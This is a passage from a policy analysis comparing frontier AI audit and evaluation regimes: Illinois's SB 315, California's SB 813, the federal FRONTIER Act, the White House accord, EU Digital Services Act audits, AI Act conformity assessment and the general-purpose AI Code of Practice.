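The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. An accounting firm that has hired such specialists could therefore qualify. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Few such standards and practices exist for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what an adequate audit involves.

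### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor all materials that are reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. "Materials" clearly covers documents and logs, but it is less clear that it covers staff interviews or tests on the models, which the FRONTIER Act would expressly allow. An auditor should settle this in the contract before starting the audit.

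The developer may protect its secrets or public safety by requiring the auditor to work on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement, and by restricting copying and note-taking. These limits make theft less likely, but an auditor that can't take notes can't keep the working papers others would need to check its work later. One compromise would be to let the auditor keep full notes in a sealed archive at the developer's office, where a second auditor could read them.

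### The report and its redactions

The lead auditor must sign a report that covers:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for better compliance
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry them out
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
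- the names of the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed those conflicts.

Unlike California's AB 1405, the act doesn't require the auditor to disclose gaps in its access.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

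State officials may ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact that version too, so the full report may stay between the developer and its auditor unless the state obtains it in a lawsuit. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years. The audit also provides a modest check on excessive redaction. It covers the section containing the redaction rules, so the next year's auditor can compare the redacted and unredacted versions and report any unjustified redactions.

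### Whether a weak framework could pass

The audit covers only the developer's duties under section 10 of the act, because the statute refers to "this Section". The auditor doesn't have to check the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the act.

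Section 10 mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*. It describes the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The auditor checks whether the framework covers these topics and whether the developer follows it.

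The act sets no minimum standard for any of them. Suppose one developer promises to test every model before release for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and then skips a test. The auditor would probably have to report a material deviation. A second developer promises only to "consider appropriate testing in light of the circumstances", and does so without testing anything. An auditor might object that this barely describes an approach, but the developer could probably pass by adding a few more paragraphs of similar text. A company that breaks its own framework also risks a fine, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

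The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had pressed for faster testing of models, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks, months before the break-in at Hugging Face (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). An Illinois auditor could report such a lapse as a deviation if OpenAI had promised those checks in its framework, but might have nothing to report if it hadn't.

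Several parts of the act make a weak framework harder to defend. Customers, journalists and competitors can read the framework, and the developer must publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban gives the auditor its best opportunity to examine the substance, because the auditor can report a developer that publicly calls the risk low when the developer's own tests suggest otherwise. However, the act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an overconfident conclusion might not be a violation.

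A precise framework gives the auditor much more to check than a vague one. Anthropic's policy contains a numerical threshold for how much AI is speeding up research, so outsiders could argue about whether the company had crossed it. Illinois's audits will therefore be most demanding for developers that have made the most specific promises. A customer or insurer should read the framework before the audit report and ask whether keeping every promise in it would be enough.

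Illinois could set minimum thresholds in law, but they would soon go out of date. A better fix would be to have the auditor also give an opinion on whether the framework is adequate for the developer's current models. Auditors would disagree about this more often than about compliance, and the report would have to explain the auditor's reasoning.

### The first audits and the fines

The Illinois act's duties to have a framework and to have it audited both begin on January 1, 2028. An auditor hired that month could examine how the developer had designed its procedures, but would have few records showing whether staff followed them. The act doesn't specify the period an audit must cover or a deadline for finishing it, so the first informative reports may not appear until 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before then.

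The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, failing to publish the report and failing to follow the developer's own framework. A bad audit report carries no penalty by itself, but it could be evidence of a violation.

A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. It is also about what Brundage and colleagues expect a single audit at their second assurance level to cost, so a developer could save money by skipping its first audit. But the public could find out. From 2027, every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can then use the list to check which developers' audit reports are missing. New York City has no such list for hiring tools.

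Illinois will also charge these developers for the cost of administering the act, so its emergency management agency shouldn't have the money problems that New York City's regulator described. But the act requires officials to review incident reports and doesn't require them to review audit reports. If nobody in government reads the audits, only outsiders will be left to check them, and they can see only the redacted versions.

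Private parties can't sue under the Illinois act, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact, so a developer that passes an audit can still be sued. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Passing an Illinois audit wouldn't block a similar claim, because the suit was brought partly under a California law on computer access and fraud.

### When a federal audit can replace the Illinois one

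Section 17 lets a developer comply with federal requirements instead of the Illinois ones. The state's emergency management agency must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. To qualify, the federal document must:

- set rules for reporting serious incidents that are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, or stricter
- aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways
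- require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, under rules that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

The developer then declares that it will follow the federal document, and Illinois treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it follows that document. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also violates the Illinois act. Illinois could therefore penalize a developer for ignoring federal guidance that the federal government isn't enforcing. The developer can withdraw its declaration and return to the Illinois rules.

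The federal audit would have to cover incident reporting, whereas Illinois auditors need only look at how the framework deals with incidents.

Nothing the federal government had produced by early December 2026 seems to qualify. The White House accord is voluntary, so it doesn't require audits. The administration has also prepared a framework for vetting frontier models before release, but Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish it. Illinois would struggle to show that an unpublished framework was equivalent to a public law. The FRONTIER Act is the most plausible candidate if Congress passes it, though Congress could also override the state laws altogether, which would make section 17 irrelevant.

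The act doesn't accept another state's audit as a substitute. A developer could still hire one auditor to collect evidence for several laws, as long as the auditor reached a separate conclusion on each. Illinois has also reserved the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago couldn't add its own audit requirement.

### How California's SB 813 shrank

California's SB 813 began as a plan to certify AI systems and protect their developers in court. Legislators later removed most of that plan, according to the official summaries of the bill's successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

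Under the original bill, the attorney general would have approved private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each organization would have needed a plan for keeping risks acceptable, including risks from cyberattacks, weapons, malign persuasion and models that act autonomously or copy themselves elsewhere. It would have certified AI models and applications and withdrawn the certificate from any that stopped meeting its requirements.

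If a model injured someone or damaged property while its certificate was in force, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

Legislators then replaced the attorney general with a new state commission, renamed the private bodies *independent verification organizations* (IVOs) and dropped the presumption. In a later version, the commission would have written standards for AI auditors and decided which of them qualified as IVOs. The final version dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency, which will also run the auditor registry under AB 1405.

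SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026. The agency must begin selecting and regulating IVOs by January 1, 2028. IVOs must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying suitable measures and methods. The agency must convene working groups on standards and selection criteria and report their findings to the Legislature. Each IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting at least 12 months after the state designates it. The law does not require developers to hire an IVO.

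Removing the presumption took away developers' main reason to seek a certificate and to look for the most lenient certifier. California will still approve auditors, but this could be more useful in Illinois, which requires audits and approves no auditors, than in California, which requires no frontier audits. A developer could cite a California designation as evidence that its Illinois auditor is competent, though Illinois officials wouldn't have to accept it. Engadget reported in December 2026 on another California bill, the Assure Act, which is not yet law.

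### Connecticut's pilot and the value of a certificate in court

Connecticut is starting smaller, with a pilot of up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Such a pilot's effect on developers' behavior depends largely on how much a certificate helps them in court.

A law can let the judge or jury consider a verifier's certificate alongside other evidence, as Connecticut does with anti-bias testing of hiring tools. It can create a presumption of reasonable care, as California's original bill did, so that an injured person starts at a disadvantage. Or it can block the lawsuit entirely, even if the verifier missed an obvious fault. More developers take part when the protection is stronger, but the verifier's mistakes then do more harm to everyone else.

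A state should therefore find out how reliable its verifiers are before it gives their certificates much legal weight. With only five IVOs, it could have two of them assess the same model separately, then compare their conclusions. If they often disagreed, a certificate from either would be poor evidence of reasonable care.

### The federal bill and the White House accord

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) in the U.S. House of Representatives, and it has been in committee since July 2026. Its licensed verifiers would report at least twice as often as Illinois's auditors, and directly to a federal official as well as to the developer.

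The only nationwide audit commitment in force is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). The companies promised to monitor their models, maintain "robust internal controls" and engage an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work. They also promised to have a board committee review the reports of internal and external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

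The accord gave no dates. In December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
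| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee check whether the company is complying |

The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they would presumably apply, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The accord has the same weakness as the Illinois act, but lacks the act's required topics and public report. It sets no deadline for completing an audit. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

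Desai, who runs an audit firm, points out that the accord also doesn't explain how an auditor could resist a developer that disputes a finding and presses for a narrower scope. A company can partly fix this in its own contract by letting the auditor report directly to the board committee and giving management no right to edit the findings.

### The four schemes compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
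|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audit duty from January 1, 2028 | Law; first steps due by January 1, 2028 | Bill in committee | Voluntary, in force |
| Who selects the auditor | Developer | State designates IVOs, but developers need not hire one | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer, if there is a fee | No audit required | Developer | Developer |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with section 10 and the developer's own framework | Risks of an AI system or model | Catastrophic risk from the developer's models | Whether internal controls work |
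| Who sees the report | Developer; the state and public get redacted copies | IVOs send yearly reports on their work to the agency and Legislature | Developer and a federal official, at the same time | Developer's board committee |
| What a pass earns | Evidence of compliance, but no protection from lawsuits | No presumption of reasonable care | The developer meets its duty to undergo assessment | Nothing in law |

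In all four schemes, the developer can choose its auditor. The FRONTIER Act limits that choice most and gives the government the most information, but it is furthest from taking effect.

### What developers and critics want

OpenAI supports the rules that California, New York and Illinois have in common. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company sees them as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". This would let a developer run one compliance program for the whole country. The Illinois audit requirement complicates that plan, although an audited developer could show the same report to regulators elsewhere.

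State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois act, argues that safeguards should be in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. The president also opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus in Congress "elusive". A federal audit duty therefore looks unlikely soon, so the Illinois act matters more than a single state's law normally would.

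The accord's signatories describe it as a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that how to address AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion. The accord allows for later laws that would make its steps mandatory. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

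Outside experts are divided over the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks it balances regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia is skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, and warns that incidents like the recent break-ins will have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

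Pascal's objection applies to the Illinois act too, because an audit of whether a company kept its promises does little to change the competition that may have made those promises weak. But liability works better when injured people can find out what the developer knew and did. An audit report that records a skipped test could help them prove carelessness, provided the developer hasn't redacted it and the framework had promised the test.

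## European audit duties: online platforms, high-risk systems and general models

The European Union has three schemes for outside checks, each with a different job for the outsider. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with it. The AI Act of 2024 requires an outside assessment of some high-risk AI systems before sale, but lets most vendors assess their own. A voluntary Code of Practice calls on developers of the most advanced general models to allow outside testing of those models.

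Under EU law, the *provider* of an AI system is the company that puts it on the market under its own name. The vendor is the provider of the hiring tool.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the DSA requires audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These audits cover the algorithms that decide what those users see. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes DSA risk assessments and audits the starting point for assessing AI systems built into these platforms.

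The platform selects and pays the auditor. When the law was a draft, the Counter Extremism Project's *Proposed Digital Services Act* (2021) called for separating auditing from consulting, so that auditors would not go easy on a client to protect other contracts. The final law partly separates them. A firm cannot be the auditor if it sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to sell any for the next 12. It also cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules are stricter about consulting than New York City's or California's, which mostly rely on a general test of independence.

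*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out the audit procedure, requires the platform to check the auditor's independence before hiring it. This leaves the first check to the company with the most to gain from a lenient auditor. A platform's financial auditor is also allowed to do the DSA audit, even though the auditor may earn far more from the financial work.

The rules on access are much stronger. The auditor can demand data, documents, staff interviews, and access to premises, computer systems and test environments, including those of subcontractors. The platform may not influence the auditor's methods or samples, and the auditor must attach their contract with the platform to the report. Each audit period must begin where the last one ended, so a platform can't exclude a period when it performed badly.

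For every legal obligation, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with high but not absolute confidence. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so readers can't tell from the overall opinion whether a platform had one lapse or fifty, and they need the separate conclusions. If a platform had 80 obligations and an independent 98% chance of meeting each one, it would avoid a negative opinion only about 20% of the time.

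The platform sends the audit report to regulators and must publish it within three months. If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

### What the first platform audits found

Nineteen companies published their first DSA audit reports at the end of 2024. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of them and found that most revealed little serious non-compliance. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, while KPMG audited TikTok and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, which found considerably more problems than the other auditors. This may be because X complied less, but FTI also worked differently.

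The auditors differed most clearly on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, including the duty to assess risks to society. EY reasoned that the investigation might produce significant contrary evidence. X's risk assessments were also under investigation, but FTI audited them and reported that it had seen no evidence that they were robust.

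The DSA lets an auditor leave out something it was unable to audit, provided it explains why. But EY stated that Facebook had cooperated fully, so it is hard to see what prevented the work. An investigation into an area is a reason to test it more, since a breach is most likely there.

Holznagel also complains that auditors avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's assurance report left "making interpretations, defining ambiguous terms" to Meta. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook defined "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate. Auditors who accept such definitions are checking whether the platform follows its own rules, much as auditors in Illinois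 will check whether developers follow their own frameworks.

Holznagel argues that the law itself is the standard and that auditors must interpret it. The Commission's regulation is less clear. Under it, auditors are to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks, and should conclude "positive with comments" if the platform meets a benchmark but they have remarks about the benchmark itself. A cautious auditor could use that wording to avoid a negative conclusion when a benchmark is too weak to satisfy the law. The Commission could prevent this by stating that such a benchmark requires a negative conclusion.

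Testing was also limited. The DSA entitles users to a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't keep this setting on after users chose it, but EY didn't mention the problem. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", which are the part of the service most likely to spread harm. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports.

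The reports had some value because they made platforms' private definitions public, so regulators and campaigners can now challenge them. Holznagel suggests that the Commission could also treat a poor audit as a breach by the platform, or question whether the auditor is qualified. These were the first of the yearly audits, and later ones may be better.

### Which high-risk AI systems need an outside assessor

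The AI Act treats a system as high-risk mainly if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment, such as a medical device, or if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which covers matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with its amendments.

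An outside assessor is called a *notified body*, a private or public organization that a national authority designates and supervises. The provider can usually choose which one to hire.

| System | Who assesses it | Longest certificate | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety component of a regulated product | Usually a notified body; some product laws let the manufacturer do it by following official standards | 5 years | August 2, 2028 |
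| Biometric system, if the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 4 years, if a notified body is used | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric system without such standards | Notified body | 4 years | December 2, 2027 |
| Hiring, education, credit and other listed uses | The provider itself | None | December 2, 2027 |

The hiring tool therefore needs no outside assessor in Europe. Its vendor assesses the tool itself, signs a declaration that it complies, applies the CE mark and registers it in an EU database. The mark doesn't show that anyone independent has checked the tool, though an employer might reasonably assume so. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) points out that EU law does require third-party assessment of syringes and boilers.

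EU law makes it easier than New York City's law to find out who is covered. An employer in New York can decide privately that the bias audit law doesn't apply to its tool. In the EU, a provider that considers its Annex III system too harmless to count as high-risk must document its reasons, register the system and show the documentation to regulators on request. A provider can't claim this exemption for a tool that profiles applicants.

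The Omnibus postponed the Act's original dates to those in the table because official standards, national authorities and arrangements for outside assessment were all behind schedule. Lawmakers considered linking the start to the arrival of standards but preferred fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

To ease the shortage of assessors, the Omnibus lets bodies that already assess regulated products also assess the AI in them for 18 months, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin. The arrangement helps manufacturers that want a certificate early, but the bodies will need full designation under the AI Act to continue assessing the AI after it ends.

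### What ends an assessment

A notified body's certificate expires and can be renewed only after a new assessment, while a vendor's own assessment of a hiring tool has no expiry date. The notified body also periodically audits the provider's quality management, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements.

Whichever kind of assessment the provider used, it must repeat it after a *substantial modification*, even if the modified system stays with its existing customers. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system that keeps learning after sale doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance.

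This rule fits the evidence better than New York's one-year limit. But the provider usually decides whether a change is substantial, and it can avoid some reassessments by describing many possible changes at the start. Certificates also expire, which is a useful backstop, but four or five years is too long when models change within months.

The rules are also more lenient for older systems. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and postpone improvements, including safety improvements.

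### How far a deployer can rely on the provider

A European employer that uses a vendor's tool must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the tool at work. These duties resemble the customer tasks listed in the reports that payroll providers share with their clients. The employer doesn't have to repeat the vendor's assessment or hire its own auditor.

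The instructions should state the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. An employer should ask for those figures before buying. The Act doesn't require the employer to calculate selection rates for its own applicants, so a problem caused by the employer's cut-off or mix of jobs could go unnoticed.

The Omnibus makes such a check easier. Data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity, and the original Act made an exception only for providers looking for bias in high-risk systems. Deployers can now use the exception too, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. They still have to obtain the data, and many applicants may prefer not to provide it.

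A deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, unless a contract assigns the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, for instance by retraining the hiring tool on its own employees in a way the vendor's assessment didn't cover.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants would probably be in this position.

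The original provider then normally has to give the new provider the necessary information and technical help, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance. In that case, the employer with the chatbot could be fully responsible for assessing a system whose underlying model it can't examine.

This division prevents a deployer from relying on an assessment of a system it has since changed, but small employers may become providers without noticing. An employer shouldn't become a provider by changing the minimum score within a range the vendor has assessed, but it might by adding its own scoring instructions. Vendors should list the permitted settings.

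### When general models need external evaluation

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning risks of large-scale harm that are specific to the most capable models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several US state laws. *AI Audits*, a comparison of European and US rules, explains that the Act requires developers to evaluate these models but not to hire an outside auditor.

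The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further and commits developers that sign it to external evaluation as well as their own. Signatories must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer chooses the evaluators, who need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security.

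The evaluators should get enough access, information, computing power and time. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, which is about the shortest period Brundage and colleagues envisage for their lowest assurance level. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* calls for more detail about external evaluations in future versions. This is reasonable because a developer and an evaluator can easily disagree about what access is "adequate".

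This is testing rather than an audit, because the Code doesn't require evaluators to judge the developer's whole argument that the risk is acceptable. They may show, for example, that a model can help with a cyberattack. The EU's AI Office judges the whole argument, and it receives the developer's full *Model Report*. The report must include any available external reports, explain the choice of evaluator and describe the access the evaluators had, unless they describe their access to the AI Office directly.

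The Code also calls for continued outside testing after release. Developers should give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. They normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Researchers in the United States who test models without an invitation have long asked for similar protection.

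### The two exceptions

A developer may go ahead without external evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Soder and Oueslati had recommended a similar exemption, with a four-week search, because there were still few evaluators. A developer could offer such poor terms that nobody suitable applies, so the AI Office should ask to see the terms as well as the result of the search.

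The other exception applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier *reference model*. It works separately for each risk, so a new model might need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The developer must show that:

- the new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk
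- no known difference in its design, abilities or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it usually has to use one of its own. If that model later loses its reference status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

Reusing evidence in this way is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, because repeating every test would take up scarce evaluators' time and reveal little. But a model can serve as the reference without any external evaluation if it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 and there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

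Small differences can also accumulate. Suppose outsiders test one model, each of the next ten scores one point higher than the one before, and the developer treats each gain as minor. If every model serves as the reference for the next, the tenth will score ten points above the only one that outsiders tested. The Code requires a safety margin and a full internal assessment of each new reference model, which should limit this, but it doesn't limit how many reference models can follow one another without a new external test. Comparing every new model with the last one that outsiders tested would solve the problem.

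Besides affecting the tests before release, the exception removes the duty to give outside researchers free access for each risk where the model qualifies. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its Model Report. An error in the comparison could therefore remove several chances to discover it.

### How signatories have applied the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Most of the 21 don't build frontier models, and the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies (Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*).

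Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are not on the list. These four make up half of the eight leading developers that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) assesses against the Code's provisions on external evaluation. They are still subject to the AI Act if they offer such models in the EU, but have to show compliance in another way.

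There is little public evidence of how signatories use the exceptions. Developers send their Model Reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe. An outsider who finds no external evaluation therefore can't tell whether the developer used an exception, kept the results private or ignored its commitment. Outsiders face the same problem when they find no audit under New York's bias audit law.

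Some signatories work with outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part in METR's risk report in early 2026. But Meta also took part and hasn't signed the Code, so the Code may not explain why the others did.

The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general models began only on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Signing the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies, so the AI Office can still question its choice of evaluator or its use of an exception. Whether the Office does so will depend partly on staffing, and the drafters wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Publishing a yearly count of external evaluations and of each exception would let outsiders see whether the commitment is working without revealing trade secrets.

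### Selection, scope and reuse compared

| | Platform audits | High-risk systems | General models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The platform chooses, subject to rules on conflicts | Most providers assess themselves; others usually choose a notified body | The developer chooses the evaluator |
| Scope | All of a platform's main duties over a full year | One system, for its intended purpose | The systemic risks of one model |
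| Reuse | Each platform needs its own audit, though regulators and researchers can use the report | One assessment serves every deployer until a substantial modification | Evidence about one model can excuse another from testing |
| Best feature | Legal access and public reports | A clear rule for when a deployer becomes responsible | Tests before release, with access to versions that have fewer safeguards |
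| Worst feature | Auditors can adopt the platform's own definitions | No outsider checks most listed uses | Outsiders can't see when developers use the exceptions |

None of the three schemes assigns auditors at random or requires a second team to repeat part of the work. Duflo and colleagues tested these two measures together in Gujarat. They would be easiest to try under the DSA, because the Commission already receives every report and could have another firm re-test a few obligations at each platform.

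Companies object to the cost of outside assessment, but Soder and Oueslati argue that it is minimal for developers that spend millions or billions on training a model. They add that without outside assessment, small companies building on the model would have to investigate it themselves, usually with no power to demand information from the developer. Their argument is convincing for frontier models and the largest platforms, but much weaker for a small vendor of hiring software, which might have to pay for a full review by a notified body out of modest sales. An outside calculation of selection rates would cost far less and would address the harm that most concerns applicants.

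The other common objection is that audits cannot be fair until there are agreed standards. The first DSA audits partly support this, since auditors lacked detailed standards and relied on the platforms' definitions. But FTI set some criteria of its own. For example, it used published readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clearly written. Auditors can start with duties that are easy to measure and explain how they interpreted the rest.

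Waiting for standards also has a drawback specific to the AI Act. Providers of biometric systems need a notified body only if official standards are missing or they haven't fully applied them. Once the standards are available, providers that fully apply them can choose to assess themselves, so the number of outside assessments may fall just as assessors get firm criteria to use.
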